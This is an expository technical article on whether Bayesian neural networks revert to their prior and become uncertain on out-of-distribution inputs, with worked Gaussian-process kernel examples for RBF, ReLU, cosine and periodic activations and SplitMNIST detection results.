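# Reversion to the prior far from the training data: how Bayesian neural networks express uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

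## Bayesian neural networks and inputs unlike the training data

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. An ordinary network has one value for each weight, whereas a BNN averages the predictions of many weight settings, and the settings that fit the training data well count for more. The average reflects disagreement between plausible weight settings, which a single network can't capture. Such disagreement means that the training data have not settled the answer.

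That information would be most useful for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Suppose a company trains an image classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and a user uploads a photograph of an aeroplane. The classifier has two outputs, a probability of "cat" and a probability of "dog", and the two must sum to one. "Neither" is not available. The most useful output would be close to half and half, so that a person or another program could notice the problem, but ordinary training does nothing to ensure it. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out, such a classifier may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain the features that separate cats from dogs. (Confidence here means the probability of the most likely class.)

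A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive, and the data then narrow it. This suggests that where there are no data, the model should remain as uncertain as it was at the start, and so be cautious without extra work. Whether this holds for neural networks depends on details left out of this informal argument, starting with what the prior is a distribution over.

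### From a prior over weights to a prediction

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label, $w$ is the full list of weights and $f(x;w)$ is the network's output. In a classifier, the output is a set of raw scores, called logits, which a final function converts into class probabilities.

The *prior* $p(w)$ says which weight settings are plausible before training. A common choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The *likelihood* measures how well a given setting accounts for the training set $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ labelled examples:

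$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i\mid f(x_i;w)).$$

Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after training:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

To predict the label $y_*$ of a new input $x_*$, a BNN averages over the whole posterior. The result is the *posterior predictive distribution*:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y_*\mid f(x_*;w))\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

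Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that nobody can compute the posterior exactly except for the simplest networks. In practice, people draw a limited number of weight settings from an approximation to the posterior and average the resulting predictions.

Ordinary training skips the average altogether. It looks for the single weight setting with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or *MAP estimate*:

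$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\Big[\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid f(x_i;w))+\log p(w)\Big].$$

With the Gaussian prior above, the last term equals $-\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma_0^2$ plus a constant. This is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. So a conventionally trained network already has a prior of sorts, but it has no record of the other weight settings that would have fitted the data nearly as well.

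A prior over weights is hard to interpret by itself because few people have beliefs about individual weights. It is easier to interpret through the functions it produces. Each weight setting drawn from $p(w)$ defines one function from inputs to outputs, so the prior over weights gives a *prior over functions*. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) stress that both the architecture and the weight prior shape this prior over functions. For example, if a network $f(x;w)=wx$ has a single weight with a standard Gaussian prior, its prior over functions consists of straight lines through the origin. The prior standard deviation of the output is 1 at $x=1$, 10 at $x=10$, and 0 at $x=0$. Returning to the prior can therefore mean different levels of uncertainty at different inputs.

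The expectation that a BNN will be uncertain away from its training data goes back to David MacKay's work in the early 1990s. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) put error bars on the weights and outputs of regression networks. *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (MacKay, 1992) argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior, and gave a computationally light approximation that "moderates" the output of the most probable network. For example, if the most probable weights give a logit of 3, the classifier's output is about 95 per cent, but if the posterior spreads that logit with a standard deviation of 3, the averaged probability falls to about 80 per cent. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, credit MacKay with showing experimentally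 that a BNN's uncertainty is naturally high in regions without training data. No theorem supported this observation, and nearly thirty years later Kristiadi and colleagues still described the theory as lacking.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a photograph too blurry to show which animal it contains, and remains even when the right function is known. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which function is right, and more data can in principle reduce it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use the example of a weather forecaster. A forecaster who is very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent is expressing aleatoric uncertainty, while one who offers 20 per cent as a best guess from scanty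 data also has epistemic uncertainty. In a BNN, epistemic uncertainty appears as differences between the predictions of weight settings drawn from the posterior.

The usual way to separate the two relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$ the entropy is $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, in bits. With two classes it runs from 0, when one class is certain, to 1, when the split is even. Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied the following identity to BNNs:

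$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\big)}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Here $p_w$ is the prediction of one weight setting and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the posterior. The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions and represents the aleatoric part. The remaining term, the mutual information between the label and the weights, measures how much the individual predictions disagree and represents the epistemic part.

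Two equally weighted models are enough to see the identity at work:

| Model A, P(cat) | Model B, P(cat) | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last three rows have the same averaged prediction, half cat and half dog. In the second row, both models treat the picture as ambiguous. In the fourth, each model is certain and they contradict each other. Someone looking for unfamiliar inputs would want to flag the fourth picture and might well accept the second. The identity implies that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. If the averaged prediction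 is confident, the measured disagreement must therefore be low too. Smith and Gal expected both mutual information and predictive entropy to rise on inputs far from natural images.

The formula does not fully justify the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model class and the input features. Mutual information is also an imperfect measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, if an image shows either a cat or a dog and every probability of "cat" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. A posterior split evenly between "certainly a cat" and "certainly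 a dog" gives one bit, although it excludes every probability in between.

The standard definition makes epistemic uncertainty the part that more data will remove, but whether more data removes it depends on which inputs the data covers. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample with two types of input and one hidden coin toss. Labels on the first type are random and unrelated to the coin, while the label on the second type is the result of the toss. If every training example is of the first type, the mutual information at the second type stays at one bit however large the training set grows, yet a single label from the second type brings it to zero. Similarly, a million more photographs of cats and dogs may not reduce a classifier's epistemic uncertainty about an aeroplane.

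Aleatoric uncertainty is also hard to interpret far from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning observe that label noise exists only where the process that produces the data is defined, and there is no true probability that an aeroplane is a cat. A BNN still gives an expected entropy for the aeroplane, but the value reflects how the sampled networks extrapolate. Partly for this reason, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to an often-repeated claim from 2017 that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. They argue that expected entropy is an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that this estimate can be very poor.

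### What counts as out of distribution

D'Angelo and Henning treat an input as *out of distribution* (OOD) if it is improbable under the distribution $p(x)$ that produced the training inputs, or lies outside the distribution's support, the region where $p(x) > 0$. Li and colleagues distinguish two types of change that produce such inputs. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the labelling rule still holds, as when the cats appear as cartoons or the camera adds noise. Under *semantic shift*, the inputs belong to classes the model has never seen, as the aeroplane does. Researchers also distinguish near OOD inputs, such as a fox shown to the cat-dog classifier, from far ones, such as the aeroplane.

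Users should want different behaviour from the model on the two types of input. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so an uncertain model may miss a correct answer it could have given. The model has no correct answer to give for the aeroplane, so it loses nothing by being uncertain.

There is no generally agreed mathematical definition of out-of-distribution (OOD), and D'Angelo and Henning explain why the obvious candidates fail. A rule that rejects everything outside the distribution's support would be too strict. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and slight camera noise is enough to move a photograph outside it, so the rule would reject a slightly grainy picture of a cat. A threshold on probability density also fails, because density is misleading when inputs have many dimensions. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest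 at the centre, yet almost every sample lands about 32 units away from it. A point at the centre would pass any density test while looking like no actual sample. A test could instead use the "typical set", the shell where the samples do fall, but it would have to examine a group of inputs together and so couldn't judge a single photograph.

Experimenters therefore choose a dataset to represent OOD inputs. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, held back the last three classes of two standard image collections and counted those as OOD. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, started from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used pictures of textures and wildlife from other collections as far OOD inputs. They call an input from a never-seen distribution "the prototypical case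 of ignorance", which describes the intuition fairly. But a result on one chosen dataset is weak evidence about other OOD inputs, and a guarantee about OOD inputs in general would first need a definition of them.

### Reversion, maximum uncertainty and the training average

When people say that a model "falls back" on unfamiliar inputs, they may mean any of three outcomes. Suppose the cat-dog training set contains 900 cats and 100 dogs.

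*Maximum uncertainty* means that the classifier gives every class the same probability. For the aeroplane, that is 50 per cent cat and 50 per cent dog, an entropy of one bit, regardless of the proportion of cats to dogs in the training set.

*Return to the training average* means that the output drifts to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises training loss for a model that ignores its input. If such a model always gives "cat" the probability $q$, its average loss is

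$$L(q)=-0.9\log q-0.1\log(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q=0.9$, the frequency of cats in the training set. The model then classifies the aeroplane as a cat with 90 per cent confidence and an entropy of 0.47 bits. A safety rule that accepts any prediction above 80 per cent would accept this one but reject the even split. With 500 cats and 500 dogs, both predictions would be 50 per cent, which may be why discussions based on balanced benchmarks seldom distinguish them.

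*Reversion to the prior* is a claim about the whole distribution of the function's value at the new input: after training it is the same as it was before,

$$p(f(x_*)\mid\mathcal{D})=p(f(x_*)).$$

The prediction the user sees in that case depends on the prior. If the prior for the logit is symmetric around zero, the averaged prediction is 50 per cent, so reversion and maximum uncertainty look alike. The sampled networks may still disagree widely or hardly at all. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 5 on the logit, most of them are confident in one direction or the other, and the mutual information is about 0.65 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all of them predict close to one half, and it is about 0.002 bits. A detector based on disagreement would flag the aeroplane in the first case and miss it in the second, though the model has reverted completely to its prior in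 both. A designer who knows that dogs will be rare might instead centre a narrow prior on a logit of 2.2, which corresponds to 90 per cent cat, and a fully reverted prediction would then look like the training average.

An even split is therefore weak evidence of reversion to the prior. Every network in the posterior might have learned to give a probability of one half for that kind of picture, as in the second row of the table, and the posterior would then be far narrower than the prior.

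In regression, where the output is a number, maximum uncertainty has no direct counterpart because no probability distribution is uniform over the whole number line. The other two outcomes remain distinct in principle. A model of house prices with a zero-mean prior would revert to a price of zero with very wide error bars, while a return to the training average would give the mean price in the data. But modellers routinely subtract that mean before training, which makes the two central predictions identical, so only the width of the error bars can distinguish the two outcomes.

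## When exact Bayesian inference returns to the prior, and when it does not

A model reverts to its prior at an input $x_*$, whatever the training labels are, only if the prior makes $f(x_*)$ independent of the function's values at the training inputs. If the prior makes them dependent, Bayes' rule uses the training labels to update the distribution at $x_*$. Distance between the inputs matters only if it weakens that dependence.

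For most BNNs, nobody can compute the exact posterior, so it is hard to tell whether a poor prediction comes from the model or from the approximation. Gaussian processes avoid this problem in regression, where their posterior has an exact formula. BNNs approach Gaussian processes as the number of hidden units grows, so we can use Gaussian processes to see what exact inference does with a neural network's prior.

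### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. It is completely specified by a mean function, usually zero, and a *kernel* $k(x,x')$. The kernel gives the prior covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, so $k(x,x)$ is the prior variance at $x$. The textbook chapter *Regression* explains the posterior as the result of drawing functions from the prior and rejecting every one that disagrees with the observations. This would be far too slow to do directly, but for Gaussian distributions a formula gives the same result.

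Suppose each label is $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior at $x_*$ is then Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$m(x_*)=k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The matrix $K$ holds the prior covariances between training inputs, the vector $k_*$ holds those between $x_*$ and each training input, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The data reduce the variance from its prior value. The variance does not depend on the labels, so the error bars are the same whether the observed value is 2 or 200.

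With a single observation at $x_1$, the share of the prior variance that remains is

$$\frac{v(x_*)}{k(x_*,x_*)}=1-\rho^2\,\frac{k(x_1,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the prior correlation between $f(x_*)$ and $f(x_1)$. If $\rho=0$, the ratio is 1 and the mean is back at zero, so the model has reverted completely. If $\rho=\pm1$ and there is no noise, nothing remains to be learned at $x_*$. Further observations can only lower the variance of a GP with a fixed kernel, so a ratio that one observation holds below 1 will stay below 1 with a thousand.

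### A kernel that forgets with distance

The most common kernel is the squared exponential, also known as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

The prior variance $s^2$ is the same everywhere. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Take $\ell=1$, $s^2=1$, noise variance 0.01 and one observation, $y=2$ at $x=0$. At $x=1$ the prior correlation with the observed point is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.61$, which gives a mean of $0.61\times2/1.01\approx1.20$ and a variance of $1-0.37/1.01\approx0.64$. The same calculation at other inputs gives:

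| Input | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

The prior has mean 0 and variance 1 at every input, so by $x=3$ the model has effectively reverted to it. The distance at which this happens depends on the length scale. With $\ell=10$, the mean at $x=3$ would be 1.89 and the variance only 0.095.

Reversion is only as useful as the prior. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that the error band far from the data is exactly the one the prior gave before any observation. The band is too narrow if the prior variance is too small, which can happen when a modeller fits $s^2$ to training data that do not show how much the function varies elsewhere. For example, an economist might extend an estimated value function to wealth levels beyond the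 training range. The paper's advice in such a case is to refuse to predict, since no data support the band.

D'Angelo and Henning explain why the squared-exponential kernel suits OOD detection by comparing it with kernel density estimation. That method estimates the input density $p(x)$ by placing a small bump at each training input and adding up the bumps. The GP variance has a similar form,

$$v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i),$$

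in which each $k(x_*,x_i)$ is a Gaussian bump around a training input and $\beta_i(x_*)$ is a weight computed from the inputs. Since the first term is constant, D'Angelo and Henning describe the uncertainty as roughly a constant minus $p(x)$. High uncertainty would then mean low density, their criterion for an OOD input.

The comparison holds only loosely. The weights $\beta_i$ can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. With observations at 0 and 1 and the kernel above, the weight on the observation at 0 is about −0.11 for a prediction at $x=3$. Repeated observations at the same point also barely lower the variance. Replacing one observation at $x=0$ with a thousand would lower the variance at $x=1$ only from 0.636 to 0.632. The variance therefore depends much more on whether any training input is nearby than on how many there are.

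### Models that carry what they learn everywhere

The linear model $f(x)=wx$ with $w\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$ from the previous section is also a GP, with kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$ and prior variance $x^2$. After one observation at $x=1$ with noise variance 0.01, the variance of the weight falls from 1 to $1/101$, so the posterior variance at $x$ is $x^2/101$. The posterior standard deviation is about 1 at $x=10$ and about 100 at $x=1{,}000$. It grows without limit, which *Regression* notes is expected of a linear model.

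But growing error bars do not prove that a model has reverted to its prior. The prior standard deviation at $x=1{,}000$ is 1,000, so the posterior variance there is only about 1 per cent of the prior variance, the same as at $x=1$. The values of a straight line through the origin at any two non-zero inputs have a correlation of 1 or −1, so one observation reduces the variance by the same proportion at every such input. If the observed value was 2, the model predicts 1,980 at $x=1{,}000$, give or take about 100, although −1,000 was quite plausible under the prior.

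In a thought experiment by D'Angelo and Henning, the error bars do not even grow away from the data. Suppose a model contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and the data come from $g$ within some bounded region. Once the data have ruled out $h$, no uncertainty about the function remains inside the region or outside it. For example, let the two functions differ by 1 everywhere, with even prior odds and noise of variance 1. Each observation adds one half to the natural logarithm of the odds on average, so after 20 observations the odds in favour of $g$ are typically around 22,000 to 1 at every input, however far from the data.

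Inference in this example is exact and the model is correct, so neither approximate inference nor a wrong model can explain the certainty. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, conclude that detecting OOD inputs requires a rich set of hypotheses as well as epistemic uncertainty. The functions that fit the data have to agree on familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere. Neural networks can approximate almost any function, but this doesn't guarantee such disagreement, because a prior can include the necessary functions and still give them very little probability. The posterior will then hardly reflect them.

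With exact Bayesian inference, training data can also leave the uncertainty far from the data unchanged, as in the earlier coin-toss example, or increase it. Young shows an increase with a mixture of two GPs that behave identically on every training input and differ only in how strongly the function varies at some unfamiliar input. As training data accumulate, the mutual information between which GP is right and the label at the unfamiliar input rises. The data make the pattern shared by the two GPs clearer, so that label would be a better guide to how strongly the function varies there.

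### From a wide network to a kernel

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares GPs, BNNs and ensembles on a curve with training data from a finite interval. Methods that looked equally successful inside the interval could differ visibly outside it. The modeller sets a GP's behaviour outside the interval explicitly by choosing the kernel, whereas the behaviour of the network-based methods follows implicitly from the architecture, the training objective and the approximation to the posterior. One can isolate the architecture's contribution by working out the kernel that a network implies.

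Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, considers a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units,

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\,h(x;u_j).$$

Here $h$ is the function each hidden unit computes, $u_j$ are the unit's incoming weights, $v_j$ is its outgoing weight and $b$ is the output bias. All have independent priors with mean zero, and the outgoing weights have variance $\omega^2/H$, so that the total stays finite as the network widens. The prior covariance between two outputs is then

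$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\omega^2\,\mathbb E_u\big[h(x;u)\,h(x';u)\big],$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the output bias. The output is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the prior over functions approaches a GP with this kernel as $H$ grows. Radford Neal had proved that the limit exists, and Williams calculated the kernel for two kinds of hidden unit. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces the later extension to deep networks in which every layer becomes infinitely wide. It also notes that the limit need not be Gaussian, since weights with sufficiently heavy-tailed priors lead to a different kind of process.

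The covariance formula is the same at every width, but reversion to the prior requires independence, which zero covariance guarantees only when the function values are jointly Gaussian. In a network with a single hidden unit, $f(x)=v\max(0,ux)$, the values $f(1)$ and $f(-1)$ have zero covariance because at least one of them is always zero. Yet observing $f(1)=2$ implies that $u$ is positive, so $f(-1)$ must be zero. In the infinitely wide version, the same observation would leave the prior at $x=-1$ unchanged.

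The width a finite network needs to predict as well as the matching GP depends on the prior. In Williams's experiments with one input and sigmoidal units, which flatten out at both ends, the network usually needed hundreds of units, though ten were enough for some functions.

### What one observation tells a ReLU network

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $h(x;u)=\max(0,u^\top x)$, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Take one hidden layer with no biases and give the incoming weights independent standard Gaussian priors. Only the part of $u$ in the plane through $x$, $x'$ and the origin affects the two outputs. Let $r$ be its length, $\phi$ its direction relative to $x$, and $\theta$ the angle between $x$ and $x'$. Both units are active only when $\phi$ lies between $\theta-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Since $\mathbb E[r^2]=2$,

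$$\mathbb E_u[h(x;u)h(x';u)]=\lVert x\rVert\lVert x'\rVert\,\frac{2}{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\phi\,\cos(\phi-\theta)\,d\phi.$$

The integral equals $\tfrac12\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$, so the kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\frac{\omega^2}{2\pi}\lVert x\rVert\lVert x'\rVert\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

Setting $\theta=0$ gives the prior variance, $\omega^2\lVert x\rVert^2/2$. Unlike that of the squared exponential, it grows with the square of the input's length. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) draws the same contrast with *stationary* kernels, which depend only on the difference $x-x'$ and so have the same prior variance everywhere. Dividing the ReLU covariance by the two prior standard deviations leaves the correlation

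$$J(\theta)=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

By the one-observation formula, a noise-free label at $x_1$ leaves a share $1-J(\theta)^2$ of the prior variance at $x_*$:

| Angle between inputs | Correlation $J$ | Share of prior variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.03 |
| 45° | 0.755 | 0.43 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.90 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 |

The lengths of the inputs cancel, so distance has no effect. The model is completely certain about an input a million times further out in the same direction as the observation, because the angle between them is zero. At an input in the opposite direction, its prediction reverts fully to the prior, even if that input is close to the observation. The certainty along the ray through the observation does not require infinite width. Any ReLU network without biases, whatever its depth, satisfies $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$ for positive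 $c$, so one exact value determines the function along the whole ray. If the label is noisy, the remaining share along the ray is above zero but constant, as in the linear model.

Real networks have biases, which weaken this result. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) gives the kernel for a hidden layer with biases. A bias acts like an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, so the kernel depends on the angle between the extended inputs. With one input variable and equal variances for weight and bias, an observation at $x=1$ becomes the point $(1,1)$, while a very distant input points almost along the $x$ axis. The angle between them approaches 45°, and the posterior variance at the distant input approaches 43 per cent of the prior variance. For an observation at $x=3$, the limit is about 9 per cent. Biases therefore let the uncertainty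 return only part of the way to the prior, however distant the input.

Sigmoidal units give a similar dependence on direction. When both inputs are far from the origin, Williams's kernel, without the output bias, tends to a multiple of $1-2\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A noise-free observation then leaves the prior unchanged for inputs at right angles to the observed one, but removes all uncertainty for inputs in the opposite direction, where the correlation is −1. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) places such priors in a wider class of kernels that do not change when the input space is rotated but may change when it is shifted. Because rotation preserves angles and lengths, this invariance does not make the correlation fade with distance.

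Part of the trouble with ReLU networks is that their functions have few bends far from the origin, and between bends they are straight lines. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) contrasts a finite set of ReLU features, for which the variance grows quadratically, with an infinite series of features at regular intervals, for which it grows cubically. In the simplest version of the infinite case, with possible bends spread evenly from zero to infinity, the prior variance at $x$ is $x^3/3$ in suitable units. A noise-free observation at $x=1$ leaves 79 per cent of the prior variance at $x=10$ and 98 per cent at $x=100$. The new bends add variance faster than the observation can remove it, so the posterior variance approaches the prior variance in relative terms as both grow.

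### Networks whose correlations fade

Some activation functions give kernels much closer to the squared exponential. D'Angelo and Henning use a hidden layer of cosines. If the incoming weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/d$ for $d$ inputs, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the hidden and output biases, the kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\Big(e^{-\sigma_w^2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2d}+e^{-\sigma_w^2\lVert x+x'\rVert^2/2d-2\sigma_b^2}\Big).$$

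The first exponential is a squared-exponential kernel, and the second becomes negligible at moderate distances from the origin. The constant $\sigma_b^2$ does not decay with distance, because it comes from the output bias, an offset that all inputs share. With $\sigma_w^2=\sigma_b^2=1$, the values D'Angelo and Henning used, two distant function values still have a correlation of about two thirds. After one noise-free observation of $y=2$, a distant prediction would have a mean of about 1.33 and 56 per cent of its prior variance. The model remains uncertain there, but its mean has moved from the prior mean towards the training labels. Removing the output bias, or holding it at a fixed value, would restore strict reversion.

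In radial basis function (RBF) networks, which are built from Gaussian bumps, the problem is instead that the prior variance shrinks away from the origin. Williams showed that when the centres of the bumps have a Gaussian prior, the kernel is a squared exponential multiplied by a factor that decreases with distance from the origin. If the bumps and the prior on their centres both have unit width, the prior variance at a distance of 5 is about 0.02 per cent of its value at the origin. Such a network does return to its prior far from the data, but under that prior the function is almost certainly very close to its bias there. Spreading the centres over a larger area moves the problem further from the origin.

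Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, designed activation functions that imitate the Matérn family, a widely used set of kernels that includes the squared exponential as its smoothest case. The resulting networks are only locally stationary. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, show the consequence: far enough from the training data, the mean returns to the prior mean but the variance of the function drops to zero. They solve this with periodic activations. For a unit $\sqrt2\sin(wx+b)$ with $b$ uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, averaging over $b$ eliminates every term that depends on the absolute position of the inputs. This leaves

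$$k(x,x')=\int p(w)\,e^{iw(x-x')}\,dw,$$

where $i$ is the imaginary unit. The prior on the weight now determines the kernel directly. A Gaussian prior gives a squared exponential, and a Student-t prior gives a Matérn kernel. On a two-class toy problem, networks with 30 such units behaved much like their infinite-width versions and reverted to the prior outside the data.

Stationarity alone does not guarantee reversion to the prior, though Meronen and colleagues attribute the reversion to it. A GP over functions that repeat every 10 units can have a stationary kernel, yet an observation at $x=0$ is exactly as informative about the function at $x=10{,}000$ as at $x=0$. The correlation between function values also has to fade as the inputs move apart. It does in the periodic-activation networks, because a continuous distribution of frequencies makes the waves drift out of phase. A periodic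 prior can still be the better choice when the true function is periodic.

The choice of prior matters between groups of training points as well as beyond them. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) fitted models to separate clusters of data from a one-dimensional function. Models built on randomly initialised ReLU networks made confident but inaccurate predictions in the gaps between clusters. Random functions from such networks are so simple that fitting them to the observations largely determines their values in the gaps too. Models with a prior made of random waves with a chosen length scale remained uncertain there.

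### Exact inference and sampling on small problems

D'Angelo and Henning tested these differences on 20 training points in two clusters in the plane, centred at $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$. They treated the two classes as numbers to predict, so that GP regression would give an exact posterior, and mapped the posterior standard deviation of the function across the plane. With a squared-exponential kernel, the uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. The infinitely wide cosine network produced nearly the same map. The radial basis network's uncertainty faded towards the edges, as expected from its kernel.

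The kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network gave an uncertainty map that did not follow the data, even though the model solved the task well. D'Angelo and Henning say the comparison with density estimation fails here because the prior variance is not constant and the kernel does not measure distance. On a second dataset, two concentric rings of points, the ReLU models had low uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. Only the squared-exponential kernel and the radial basis networks gave high uncertainty in both areas.

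To see whether finite networks behave the same way, Henning and colleagues sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which requires heavy computation but gives the closest available approximation to a small network's exact posterior. At moderate widths, the maps resembled those of the corresponding GPs. They showed ReLU networks with as few as 5 units per layer alongside others with 100. The agreement suggests that the ReLU results come from the prior rather than from infinite width. However, they compared the maps by eye and only on two-dimensional problems, so we cannot tell from these results how often the failure would matter with real data.

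### How the scale of the weights changes the error bars

The infinite-width limit assumes that the variance of each weight shrinks as the layers grow. Many BNNs instead use the same variance for every weight. D'Angelo and Henning used HMC on a one-dimensional regression problem to compare the same ReLU network under a width-aware prior $\mathcal N(0,\sigma_w^2/H)$ and a standard prior $\mathcal N(0,\sigma_w^2)$. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed vastly. A user would therefore have no reason to prefer either prior based on accuracy on familiar inputs.

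If biases play no part, each hidden layer of 100 units makes the prior variance of the output 100 times larger under the standard prior than under the width-aware one, which explains much of the gap. The posterior error bars far from the data widen accordingly. But for one hidden layer without biases and a noise-free observation, the share of prior variance that remains is still $1-J(\theta)^2$, because the scale cancels. A wider weight prior can therefore give a ReLU network much wider error bars without bringing it any closer to reverting to the prior.

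### Image data

The squared-exponential kernel loses its clear advantage on images. D'Angelo and Henning used SplitMNIST, which divides pictures of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, such as telling 0 from 1. They trained GPs on 1,000 images per task, again as regression, and measured how well the posterior standard deviation separated familiar test images from two kinds of OOD image: the other eight digits, and pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST collection. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD image has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, with 0.5 for pure chance. The averages over the five tasks include:

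| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, $\ell=1$ | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, $\ell=5$ | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, $\ell=10$ | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, $\sigma_w^2=100$ | 99.0% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The scores for other digits vary by about 0.06 from task to task, so the small differences in that column mean little. On clothing, the ReLU kernel did slightly better than every squared-exponential kernel. The squared-exponential kernel therefore had no practical advantage, although it has the best theoretical case for OOD detection.

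D'Angelo and Henning trace this to plain distance between 784-pixel images. Some OOD images lie closer to the training images than some test images do. A short length scale leaves those test images outside the region of low uncertainty, while a long one includes the OOD images, and no setting avoids both errors. Even a GP that reverts fully to the prior with distance can be confident about OOD images if distance is a poor measure of resemblance.

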